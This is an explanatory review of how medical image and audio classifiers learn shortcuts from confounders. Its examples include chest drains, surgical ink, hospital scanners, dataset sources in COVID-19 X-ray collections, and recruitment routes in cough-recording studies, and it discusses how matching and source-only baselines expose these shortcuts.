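In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and the lung partly or completely collapses. The usual treatment is a drain, a tube through the chest wall that lets the air out and is clearly visible on an X-ray. Hospitals take further X-rays after treatment, so many archived pneumothorax images show a drain.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH's public ChestX-ray14 images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no chest drain, and then recorded which test images showed one. A drain was visible in 80% of the images with a pneumothorax. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.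 When the network predicted a pneumothorax, it was correct for 90% of images with a drain and 60% of images without.

A pneumothorax can be fatal if untreated, but it poses little danger to a patient who already has a drain. The overall score of 0.87 came mostly from patients whose pneumothorax had already been found and treated.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 cannot be attributed entirely to reliance on drains, because untreated pneumothoraces also tend to be smaller and radiologists often miss them. Subtlety alone can make a detector miss more cases. In another result from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a hip-fracture detector caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, and treatment could not explain the difference.

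*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides more direct evidence. Its pneumothorax classifiers consistently gave higher confidence scores to images that showed a drain, for both men and women. The same was true for patients without a pneumothorax, where the visibility of the pneumothorax cannot explain the difference. Drains might still accompany other signs of a recently treated lung, so the comparison is less controlled than one between images that differ only in the drain.

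An external test may not reveal this shortcut, because other hospitals' archives also contain images of patients with drains. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a model relying on common medical practice could perform well at other hospitals and still be of little clinical use. The failure would appear among untreated patients, for instance in an emergency department.

A network need not rely on drains. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues later tested a network trained to recognise a wide range of chest findings and obtained an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax. In every subgroup, with or without drains, the network passed their test for avoiding a loss of more than 0.05 in AUC, which they treated as clinically significant. Other developers have tried to remove the reliance through training, for instance by marking the edge of the collapsed lung in the training images, as in *Pneumothorax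 detection in chest radiographs*.

Researchers still use ChestX-ray14, and its images of treated patients still complicate their results. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates models that process images and text together. Because ChestX-ray14 labels some images taken after treatment as positive, the study repeats its main experiment on another collection, in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax.

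### Surgical ink

Doctors often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. If they photograph the mole once the ink is there, the ink can show that a doctor found the mole suspicious. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tests whether such ink affects a melanoma classifier. The classifier was approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths.

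The researchers photographed 130 growths, 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They made a third set by cropping the ink out of the images.

| Images of the same 130 growths | Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmless moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

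The growths were the same throughout, so differences between patients cannot explain the extra false alarms. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar experiment when they pasted the source tag from a horse picture onto a picture of a car, but here the researchers changed the real object before photographing it.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity. The ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas. This partly preserved the ranking between them but pushed many harmless moles above the fixed cut-off. A study that reported only AUC would have made the problem look minor, even though a clinic's false alarms would have more than tripled.

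The experiment shows that ink changes the classifier's output, but not how the classifier came to respond to ink. The researchers suggest that ink was more common on the melanomas in the training data than on the harmless moles. This is plausible given how doctors use the ink, but the researchers did not report counting the marks in the training images. If ink had been equally common in both groups, the response would not be a learned shortcut.

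Scale bars, the small rulers that imaging software prints on a picture, can do even more damage. Winkler, Sies, Fink and colleagues superimposed them on images and tested a classifier. Four of the scale bars did not significantly change the classifier's sensitivity but reduced its specificity to between 0%, at which it flagged every harmless mole, and 43.9%.

### Hip fractures and hospital routine

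A hospital's routines can also predict a diagnosis before anyone has looked at the image. Staff treat some orders as urgent and send patients to different departments and scanners, often because of what they already suspect. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examines how much of a fracture detector's score such information explains.

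Researchers collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. Using features from a network trained on everyday photographs, the researchers fitted models to predict 20 things from the image: the fracture, five facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 facts about hospital procedure. All 20 models beat chance. The AUC was 1.00 for predicting which model of scanner was used, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture.

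The researchers also built a source-only baseline from procedural records available when the X-ray was taken, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority. It predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, considerably better than a model using the image alone. Adding the image to these records did not improve the predictions.

Badgeley and colleagues used matching to test whether the fracture detector relied on the scanner, because being able to predict the scanner from an image does not show that the detector used it. They kept the same 207 test images with fractures and varied the fracture-free images they compared them with. As they matched the two groups on more variables, fewer of the measured factors could distinguish them.

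| How the researchers chose the fracture-free images | AUC of the fracture detector |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and procedural variables | 0.52 |

The last score is no better than chance. In an earlier version of the paper (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), the detector's sensitivity stayed at about 75% at nearly the same cut-off, but its specificity fell from 77% with random comparison patients to 37% with fully matched ones. It was flagging people whose circumstances resembled those of fracture patients, whether or not they had a fracture.

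Matching on age and sex alone had hardly changed the score, so a researcher who stopped there would have found nothing wrong. But adding the patients' symptoms to the matching also evened out the odds of fracture on the two main scanners. This is consistent with staff sending patients to different scanners according to their symptoms.

Badgeley and colleagues checked whether matching makes the test harder for any detector by applying the procedure to a hip-fracture detector from Adelaide, Australia. Its AUC was 0.99 with both random and matched comparison patients. This check was less strict because the Australian records contained fewer variables to match on, but it suggests that a detector that detects fractures well can keep its score.

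The two detectors also differed in ways that could explain why only one failed. The Adelaide team had about twice as many training images and a fracture rate of 12%. Their system located the hip joint, cropped the image to it, and kept the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai model reduced the whole X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and was trained on only 572 fracture images. Its developers built it quickly to compare many predictions, not to be the best detector. Its failure therefore shows that an AUC of 0.78 can come almost entirely from confounders, but is weak evidence of how often this happens in carefully built systems.

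Badgeley and colleagues also measured how much performance drops when the same evidence is counted twice, as happens when a doctor adjusts for a patient's age and the model has already used it. They combined the image model's output with the patient variables as though the two were independent and got an AUC of 0.84, while a single model that learned from both together reached 0.86. The difference was small but statistically significant. The patient variables alone gave 0.79, so adding the image model's output still helped despite the double counting.

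### Hospital signatures in large pretrained models

Many developers now begin with a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images. The model converts each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the developer trains only a small classifier on the embeddings. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that embeddings generally retain traces of the place an image came from, even when the foundation model was trained on images from many places.

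*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tests whether models for microscope images of tissue encode the medical centre an image came from. A simple classifier labels each image using the labels of the three training images with the most similar embeddings, so it can identify the centre only if images from the same centre have similar embeddings. All ten models in the study encoded the centre strongly, according to the summary in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), which adds that later work extended the result to 20 models and 34 centres. Processing the images beforehand did not remove the centre signatures.

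Brain scans give similar results. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could identify with high accuracy which of nine sites a scan came from. One site, in Beijing, contributed three batches made with identical scanners and settings, yet the third formed a distinct group. Standardising the equipment would evidently not remove all differences between batches. The difference here might come from how staff worked or whom they recruited.

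*Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) shows that site can also be predicted from the outputs of untrained networks. These signatures are in the images, and even a network with random weights passes them on. A high score for predicting the site therefore does not show that a foundation model learned to detect it.

It also does not show that a classifier built on the model uses the site. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) cite earlier tests in which medical models often encoded a patient's age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions. In Zech and colleagues' balanced cohort, the two hospitals' images were presumably as easy to tell apart as in the other cohorts, but telling them apart would not have improved the network's predictions.

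There is evidence that the tissue models use information about the medical centre as well as encoding it. The classifier tends to misdiagnose a tissue image when, in the model's representation, the image is closer to images of a different disease from the same centre than to images of the right disease from other centres.

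## COVID-19 chest images: when each class comes from a different place

Each hospital system that Zech and colleagues studied had patients with and without pneumonia, but in many of the first collections of COVID-19 chest images, all the infected patients came from one source and everyone else came from another. Researchers who trained classifiers on such collections in 2020 often reported near-perfect scores, but they could not tell from those collections whether a classifier had recognized the disease or the source of the image.

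### How researchers assembled the data

COVID-19 was new, so the large public archives of chest X-rays had no examples of it. Doctors all over the world sent images of infected patients to a public repository set up by Cohen and colleagues, which became the main source of positive examples. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, counted 144 frontal X-rays in the repository. For images of people without COVID-19, researchers used older archives, often the NIH collection, CheXpert (224,316 X-rays), or a set of 5,863 X-rays of children from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

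Maguolo and Nanni describe several of the resulting datasets. Narin and colleagues combined images of 50 infected patients from Cohen's repository with images of 50 healthy patients from the Kaggle set, and reported 98% accuracy. Pereira and colleagues took their images of COVID-19, healthy lungs and pneumonia from three different datasets, one for each category. Wang and colleagues reported 92% accuracy using 183 images of COVID-19 and over 13,000 others, but only 31 of their test images showed COVID-19.

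In a set like the first of these, the two classes differ in much more than the disease. The children in the Kaggle set were one to five years old, while the infected patients in such studies averaged over 40, so a classifier that only measured the rib cage would have scored very well. The images also came from different years, machines and countries. Many of the COVID-19 images were reduced-quality copies taken from scientific articles.

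Worst-case confounding occurs when every positive example comes from one source and every negative example from another. Joseph Janizek, a researcher at the University of Washington, defines it this way in an article by the university's Allen School of computer science about his work with Alex DeGrave and Su-In Lee.

### Why more of the same data cannot help

Write D for whether a patient has the disease and S for whether the image came from the repository, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Under worst-case confounding, D equals S for every image in the collection. It follows that for any rule f whatever,

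share of images with f(x) = D is equal to share of images with f(x) = S

The left side is the accuracy of f at detecting the disease, and the right side is its accuracy at identifying the repository. The two are equal in the training set and in any held-out part of the collection, of any size. The same holds for sensitivity, specificity, AUC and the average error that training is meant to reduce.

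Two researchers could label the same images, one by the patient's laboratory result and the other by the folder each image came from. If each class has its own folder, their labels are identical. With the same training procedure and the same random numbers, they would then get the same network and the same test score, whether they meant to predict the laboratory result or the folder.

Suppose the pile has 500 images from each source.

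| | From the repository | From the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 500 | 0 |
| Uninfected | 0 | 500 |

The usual remedies for confounding all need images in the two empty cells. In the scanner example, images that contradicted the mark could have exposed the mark rule, but here no image contradicts the source. Matching fails because an infected patient from the repository has no uninfected counterpart there. Some methods give more weight to rare combinations, but here the missing combinations have no images to weight. Janizek says in the Allen School article that techniques that reduce milder associations do not work when the association between disease and source is perfect.

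The argument does not prove that a network trained on these images ignored the lungs, since it may have used both the lungs and the source. It also applies only when researchers have nothing but the labelled images to go on. They might add an assumption, for instance that the source leaves no trace inside the lungs, and crop the images to the lungs, but the result would then depend on that assumption being true.

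Even 50 images from an empty cell would also help the team determine whether the network relies on the source, more than another 50,000 from the archive would. These could be X-rays of uninfected people that had reached the repository by the same route as the others. If the network classified 45 of the 50 as infected, it would be relying largely on the source. If it classified only 5 as infected, the source alone could not explain its answers.

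### Recognising a dataset with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni tested how easily a network could tell the sources apart with the disease hidden. They took images from Cohen's repository and the three archives named above, shrank each one until its shorter side measured 360 pixels, and painted a 300-by-300-pixel black square over the centre, which hid most of the lungs. The square covers 69% of a square image and less of an oblong one. They then trained AlexNet, an older and fairly small image network, to identify which of the four datasets an image came from.

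The AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999 for every pair of datasets. It stayed in that range with a square of 270 pixels, and also with a square of 240 pixels after the contrast was evened out and the top and bottom of each image were trimmed, so that neither contrast nor proportions would reveal the dataset. Signs of COVID-19 at the edge of the lungs cannot explain much of this, because the highest scores came from telling apart the three older archives, none of which contained any COVID-19.

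The network was worst at recognising images from the repository. With the largest square, it identified only 88 of 144 correctly. The AUC was still high because the network rarely mistook an archive image for a repository one. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that each archive has a distinctive look, while the repository, whose images come from doctors in many countries, does not. A network could therefore separate the classes by learning what the archives look like and labelling everything else COVID-19.

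In their other experiment, they trained the network to separate the repository from two of the archives, then tested it on held-out repository images and the third archive. The AUC fell to 0.68 when the third archive was NIH, 0.62 when it was CheXpert and 0.36 when it was the children's set. The network classified nearly every test image as COVID-19, as one would expect from a rule that gives that label to any image that looks unfamiliar.

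An AUC of 0.36 is worse than guessing. A classifier with no useful information cannot fall reliably below 0.5, so a score like this means that its rankings reflect a real difference between the classes but run in the wrong direction. Suppose, to simplify, that the image borders have an average brightness of 2 in one training archive, 3 in the other and 5 in the repository. Rating images with brighter borders as likelier to show COVID-19 would then work very well. But if the borders in the third archive have a brightness of 7, the same rule ranks its healthy children above the infected patients. Maguolo and Nanni give a similar explanation for their result, which is that the children's images differ from the other two archives even more than the repository images do. Reversing the rankings would have raised the AUC to 0.64, but nobody could have known to do so without labelled images from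 the third archive.

The black square covered the lungs in this experiment too, so 0.68, 0.62 and 0.36 measure how far a rule based on the source carries over to a new archive, not how well a network recognises COVID-19. With the lungs mostly hidden, the ideal result would have been 0.5. A team that tested an ordinary classifier on a new archive and got 0.68 might have concluded that the classifier had learned something about the disease, even though a network reached the same score here with the lungs barely visible.

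For this reason, Maguolo and Nanni ask that every study using the repository also report a source-only baseline. They add that their baseline is only a minimum, because the square hid traces of the source along with the lungs.

### Cropped lungs and a single region

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to remove these traces through careful preparation. They avoided the children's set and the images copied from articles. They used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from hospitals in Germany, Spain and Arkansas, and 1,069 pre-pandemic X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. They kept only frontal views and cropped each image to a rectangle around the lungs to remove dates, letters and arrows in the corners.

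Ben Ahmed and colleagues first trained a network on German COVID-19 images and NIH pneumonia images. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.38 on images from other sources. They consider the perfect score suspicious in itself, because no method is likely to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonias without error from the lungs alone. They point out that a radiologist could do it easily by looking at the year of the X-ray.

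They then took both classes from the public health system of the Valencia region in Spain, where one team had prepared both datasets in the same way. The AUC was 0.96 on held-out images from these sources and 0.63 on images from unseen sources. Both changes are consistent with the network having fewer source traces to use and relying somewhat more on the lungs, although two training runs on different data are weak evidence. The Spanish data still had worst-case confounding, because the COVID-19 images formed one dataset and the pneumonia images another, and the pandemic separated them in time.

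The network trained on Spanish COVID-19 images correctly classified about 88% of the images from Arkansas, while the one trained on German images correctly classified about 68%. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suggest that some confounders may be common to several sources. For example, hospitals in different countries might have X-rayed their COVID-19 patients lying down, or on a machine kept for an isolation ward. If so, testing on a new source could miss these confounders. The evidence for shared confounders is thin, however, because every patient in the Arkansas dataset had COVID-19, so accuracy there is simply the share of images that the network flagged. A network would also score higher if it flagged more people everywhere or had learned more about the disease.

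Ben Ahmed and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training the first network further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Its accuracy on those two sources improved, but each class again came from its own source, so the network may only have learned to tell the two new sources apart. Attribution maps did not make this clear, and the researchers say it remains to be shown whether the network learned anything medically relevant.

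DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reached similar results at about the same time. According to the Allen School, they trained several networks on a dataset assembled as in published studies. The networks still performed well on held-out images, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset that represented new hospitals. They then trained networks on the second dataset, which they had expected to be less confounded because its images all came from one region. Performance on outside images dropped in the same way.

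They also looked for the cues the classifiers used, with attribution maps and a second technique based on image-generating networks. The classifiers responded to text markers, the corners of the image and the patient's position, sometimes in addition to the lungs and sometimes instead of them. Attribution maps have weaknesses as evidence, but here they are consistent with the fall in accuracy. Janizek warns that the systems might appear to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over many.

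### What the large reviews found

MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) made the problem widely known. It reports on two reviews. The first, led by the epidemiologist Laure Wynants, examined 232 algorithms for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its course from any kind of medical data, and found none fit for clinical use and two promising enough for further testing. The second, by the Cambridge researcher Derek Driggs and his colleagues, covered only tools that use chest X-rays or CT scans (X-ray images of the body in slices).

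In the imaging review, 415 papers remained after a first screening of titles and abstracts. The magazine gives this as the number of tools the review looked at, but the reviewers kept only 320 papers after reading the full texts. They then set aside 258 whose methods were too poorly documented to reproduce, and assessed the remaining 62 in detail. They judged that none of the 62 described a model of potential clinical use.

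The reviewers assessed papers and did not run the models, so they did not test for shortcuts. Their verdict is nevertheless often taken to mean that all the models had learned them. Some of their criticisms concern confounding. Sixteen of the 62 papers used the children aged one to five as controls, commonly without mentioning their age. Some compared groups of patients who differed greatly in other ways, or took the images for each diagnosis from a different source. Forty-eight papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Such a test would not reveal a shortcut, but the models did not necessarily rely on one.

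The studies had other problems that would matter even without shortcuts. Many included few COVID-19 patients. Some labels were doubtful, because anyone could add images to several of the public repositories, and some researchers had decided who was infected by looking at the same images the model would classify. Driggs also describes "Frankenstein" datasets, which people had assembled from other datasets and shared under new names. Researchers who combined two of these could end up with the same image in both training and test data. One team believed it had tested its model on outside data, but that dataset already contained the training data.

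More than half of the 62 papers used at least some private hospital data. Confounding may well have been milder in that data than in the public collections, though it could still occur within a single dataset. Driggs's own group trained a model on scans of patients lying down or standing up, and it learned to predict serious illness from the patient's position. According to MIT Technology Review, other models picked up on the font that certain hospitals used to label their scans.

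### How much signal the images contained

A shortcut matters most when the target signal is weak, and in 2020 it was unclear whether an X-ray could reveal COVID-19. The usual standard for diagnosis is a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material in a swab. An infected person can test positive while their lungs look normal, and an abnormal X-ray can have many other causes. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, a study of emergency patients with shortness of breath, radiologists identified COVID-19 pneumonia with a sensitivity of 50.6% and a specificity of 73%.

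Tests best show what a classifier can learn from the images when the infected and uninfected patients attended the same hospitals at about the same time. Castiglioni, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) report such a test from Lombardy, in northern Italy, in *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*. They used 250 patients with COVID-19 and 250 without, from two hospitals, and trained each network on nine-tenths of the patients and tested it on the rest. The networks achieved an AUC of 0.89.

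A confounder remained in that training data. At the second hospital, all 115 uninfected patients came from early 2019. Staff had X-rayed 99 of them standing up, with the beam passing from back to front. Of the 115 infected patients, 87 had an X-ray at the bedside, with the beam passing from front to back, as is usual for people too ill to stand. The rule "bedside means COVID-19" would therefore have had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 86% at that hospital, and by the formula for a two-valued score,

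AUC = ½ × (87/115 + 99/115) = 0.81

The later test is more convincing. It used 110 patients whom the first hospital admitted with suspected COVID-19 over six days in March 2020. All of them had bedside X-rays and PCR tests, so neither the year nor the view could separate the classes. The AUC was also 0.81. The classifier flagged 59 of the 74 infected patients and 7 of the 36 others. Two radiologists each flagged 47 of the infected patients, and 8 and 5 of the others. This suggests that the networks had learned something useful for diagnosis from the images, at least in patients ill enough to be in hospital in the first weeks of the pandemic.

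Other tests of this kind had mixed results. *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model* (Drozdov, Szubert and colleagues, 2021) tested a classifier on 3,289 X-rays from emergency patients with symptoms at four sites in Glasgow. Some of the researchers worked for the company that developed the classifier. *Automated diagnosis and prognosis of COVID-19 pneumonia from initial ER chest X-rays* used patients from a single American emergency department, half of them infected. *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* (Baruah, Runge and colleagues, 2022) compared commercial software with three radiologists on 120 patients in South Carolina.

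In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) ran a model live in 12 Minnesota hospitals. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence*, Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues (2023) tested the commercial system CAD4COVID-XRay on people who came to clinics and hospitals in Lesotho and South Africa.

| Test | AUC of the classifier | Radiologists on the same images |
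|---|---|---|
| *Automated diagnosis and prognosis*, one emergency department | 0.89 | not compared on diagnosis |
| Drozdov and colleagues, Glasgow | 0.86 | about equal to the classifier |
| Castiglioni and colleagues, later patients | 0.81 | sensitivity 64%, specificity 78% and 86% |
| Sun and colleagues, live use | 0.70 | not compared |
| Baruah and colleagues, South Carolina | 0.68 | AUC 0.67 |
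| Murphy and colleagues, Lesotho and South Africa | 0.60 | sensitivity 30%, specificity 73% |

All of these scores are above chance but well below the 0.96 to 1.00 that Ben Ahmed and colleagues obtained on seen sources. The patients differ too much between studies for the ranking of the classifiers to be meaningful.

In the Minnesota study, the same model that had an AUC of 0.70 in live use scored above 0.95 on public datasets, which Sun and colleagues call unrealistic. Their own training data also show how hard worst-case confounding is to avoid. The positive images from their hospitals dated from 2 March to 30 June 2020, and the negative ones from October 2016 to 3 March 2020. The two periods overlapped by only two days, so the date almost perfectly predicted the label even though all these images came from the same hospital system. The researchers had isolated the lungs to discourage shortcuts,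 but they could not check from those images alone whether this had worked.

Mixing the classes within each hospital does not remove every unwanted cue. In *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors*, Aslani, Lilaonitkul and colleagues (2022) used a British national database of 18,133 X-rays from 52 hospitals, with PCR results for both classes. A network trained on the raw images had an AUC of 0.72, and in the examples shown, the attribution maps highlighted text in the corners. When they separated bedside from standing X-rays, the AUC rose to 0.81 for each group. When they also evened out the contrast and isolated the lungs, it reached 0.88 for bedside X-rays and 0.82 for standing ones.

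Removing the corner text raised the held-out score, though it should have lowered it if the text had been a strong shortcut in this database. The rise suggests that the text was a poor clue that led the network to rely less on better ones. The exact figures deserve some caution because the database holds more than two images per patient, and Aslani and colleagues do not report keeping each patient's images on the same side of the split.

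### When the lungs look normal

The lowest score in the table, CAD4COVID-XRay's AUC of 0.60 in southern Africa, is easy to misread as a shortcut failing at a new site. The software had scored 0.81 in its original test at a Dutch hospital, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*. To check the lower score, Murphy and colleagues asked a chest radiologist to score all the X-rays of infected people and an equal number from uninfected people of similar age and the same sex. He found 100 of the 153 readable images of infected people completely normal, and he flagged possible pneumonia in 30% of the infected people and 27% of the uninfected. His scores work out to an AUC of about 0.53, slightly worse than the software's.

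Murphy and colleagues conclude that most of the images contained no sign of COVID-19. The developers had trained the system on Dutch emergency patients with breathing problems in March and April 2020, while most of the infected people in the African study had mild symptoms. The radiologist's results make this a good explanation, but they don't rule out that the software also used some shortcut in the Netherlands.

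His readings also give a rough idea of the best score that anyone could expect in such a group. Among the uninfected, 97 of 162 images looked normal. Suppose that a classifier can only guess between two normal-looking images, and make the generous assumption that it orders every other pair correctly. Both images look normal in 39% of pairs, and it gets half of those wrong, so

highest AUC = 1 − ½ × (100/153) × (97/162) = 0.80

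A classifier might detect more than a radiologist does, as the one in Lombardy perhaps did, and the achievable accuracy is higher where patients are sicker. But anyone who reported an AUC of 0.99 for people like these would have to explain where the information came from. In the same population, a second AI system achieved an AUC of 0.74 using white blood cell counts from a finger prick.

### What is known about actual use

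Hospitals used some of these systems, but little about that use is public. Wynants and Driggs told MIT Technology Review that a few of the algorithms they had reviewed were already in hospitals and that private companies were marketing some. Wynants could not establish which ones hospitals were using, or how. Some hospitals said they used them only for research, and some had signed agreements with vendors that barred them from discussing their use. Wynants said she feared that the tools might have harmed patients, but she did not cite a case.

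DeGrave thought large-scale harm was unlikely. He judged clinical use of the models his team had studied to be "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally relied on PCR tests and hospitals were wary of liability. This was an informed guess, and he acknowledged that complete information was not available. There is evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, Wang and colleagues' system, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

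The better-documented uses are more modest than the claims of 2020. In Minnesota, the model's score appeared in the electronic patient record from November 2020 for investigational purposes. Sun and colleagues later published its mediocre results, and they recommend such a tool only as an addition to a doctor's judgement. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* describes a national COVID-19 screening centre that routinely used another model to move abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. That model checked for pneumonia of any kind, and the centre relied on other tests to diagnose COVID-19.

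## COVID-19 from recorded coughs and speech: when recruitment creates the link

COVID-19 often causes a cough, so researchers also tried to detect it from sound. A person would cough or speak into a phone, and a classifier would predict whether they were infected. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) used coughs that 5,320 people had recorded through a website. They reported a sensitivity of 100% for infected people without symptoms. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, suspect that this figure may reflect overfitting. By July 2022, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, had found 93 papers reporting that audio could reveal infection. In 44 of them, the AUC or a comparable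 score was above 0.90.

Coppock and colleagues tested the idea for the British government. Between March 2021 and March 2022, volunteers used one website to record a cough, three coughs in a row, three sharp breaths and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". Removing incomplete and doubtful records left 67,842 people with PCR results, of whom 23,514 were infected. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance, including who would go into each training and test set.

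### Two routes into the study

This collection avoided the obvious faults of the early X-ray collections because everyone lived in the same country, used the same website and had a laboratory test. But some people entered the study through REACT-1, a survey that sent swabs to people picked at random from health service records. Others entered through NHS Test and Trace, the public testing service, which people were told to use if they had symptoms, had met an infected person or had a positive rapid test.

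Because a random survey finds few infected people, the study also recruited through Test and Trace, where it at first mainly invited people who had tested positive (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*). Pigoli and colleagues give the numbers for the first nine months.

| Route | Infected | Uninfected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
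| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

This is close to worst-case confounding. By the formula for a two-valued score, a source-only baseline that knew only the route would have had

AUC = ½ × (13,035/13,199 + 22,857/23,819) = 0.97

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*, report an even higher figure of 0.997 for the study's main training set, which lacked the uninfected Test and Trace participants because the study's researchers had kept them all for testing. The paper adds that this figure does not show that audio classifiers use the recruitment route. Unlike a hospital scanner, a recruitment route need not leave a mark on the recording, but it can still affect what a classifier learns because it determines who takes part.

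### How recruitment strengthened the link between symptoms and infection

Coppock and colleagues illustrate the general population with a 2% infection rate and symptoms in 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people. In a population of 100,000, these rates give 1,300 infected people with symptoms and 700 without. If 60% of the infected people with symptoms get tested and join the study, but only 5% of those without symptoms do (both figures are invented), the study gains 780 infected participants with symptoms and 35 without. Symptoms are then present in 96% of its infected participants, compared with 65% of infected people in the population.

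Most uninfected participants come from the random survey, so most of them feel well. Test and Trace tested many people with ordinary colds, but the study includes few of them because it rarely invited people who tested negative. This selection strengthened a real link between symptoms and infection, whereas selection in the earlier example of lung disease and broken ribs created a link between unrelated conditions.

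In the actual study, 96% of infected participants and 27% of uninfected ones had symptoms. On a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect match), the correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66 among participants and 0.15 in the illustrative general population.

Part of that difference arises because 35% of participants were infected, compared with 2% of the illustrative population. Correlation rises when infection is more common, even if symptom rates among infected and uninfected people stay the same. With the population's symptom rates and 35% infected, the correlation would have been about 0.45. AUC does not depend on how common infection is, so it gives a fairer comparison. The question "Do you have any symptoms?" had an AUC of 0.85 among participants and 0.73 in the general population.

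Recruitment mostly changed the link between infection and having no symptoms. Among participants, having no symptoms divided the odds of infection by about 20, compared with only 2.3 in the general population. Having symptoms multiplied the odds by similar amounts in the two groups, 3.6 and 3.3. A classifier could therefore do well in this study by labelling people who sounded healthy as uninfected, but it would miss many infected people outside it.

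### Matching infected and uninfected participants

Coppock and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. The best was usually a network already trained on about two million other audio clips, and it did best on the spoken sentence. With a random split, its AUC was 0.846, almost the same as that of the yes-or-no question about symptoms.

They then used matching to remove the link between infection and the recorded symptoms. They sorted the test participants into groups with the same recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender, and answers about cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and having any symptom. Within each group, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people, chosen at random. From a group with 40 infected and 12 uninfected people, for example, they would keep 12 of each. This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people out of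 11,121.

In the matched set, any rule that uses only these variables has an AUC of exactly 0.5, because their distribution is the same in both classes. A classifier can do better only by using something else in the recording. The network's AUC fell to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644).

| Test of the network on the spoken sentence | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split | 0.846 |
| Test set with unfamiliar places, languages and ethnic groups | 0.800 |
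| People who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.818 |
| Matched test set | 0.619 |
| Matched set of people who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.621 |

The score fell only slightly in the tests on unfamiliar groups and later participants, which were meant to be demanding. Most of those participants had joined the study by the same two routes, so symptoms still predicted infection among them.

The network might have scored low on the matched test set only because symptoms were an easier clue in training, so it had not learned the sound of the disease. To check this, the researchers also trained it on matched participants, but its AUC on the matched test set rose only to 0.635. This training set had 5,198 people, about a fifth as many as the main one, so the network might still have missed a faint signal.

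In an earlier version of the paper, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) also plotted the network's internal representations of the recordings. Recordings of people who reported a cough tended to group together, and in the unmatched test set the same grouping separated the infected from the uninfected. In the matched set, the recordings still grouped by cough but no longer by infection. The plots reduce 768 numbers per recording to two, so they could hide a weak signal, but they are consistent with the network having mainly learned to recognise symptoms.

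### Comparison with a questionnaire

Before judging the classifiers, Coppock and colleagues set out three requirements for a useful acoustic signal. COVID-19 must cause it, it must reflect more than symptoms people can report themselves, and it must be common enough among infected people and rare enough among others to make screening worthwhile. A new cough meets the first requirement but not the second, because asking people about it in a questionnaire is easier than inferring it with a classifier.

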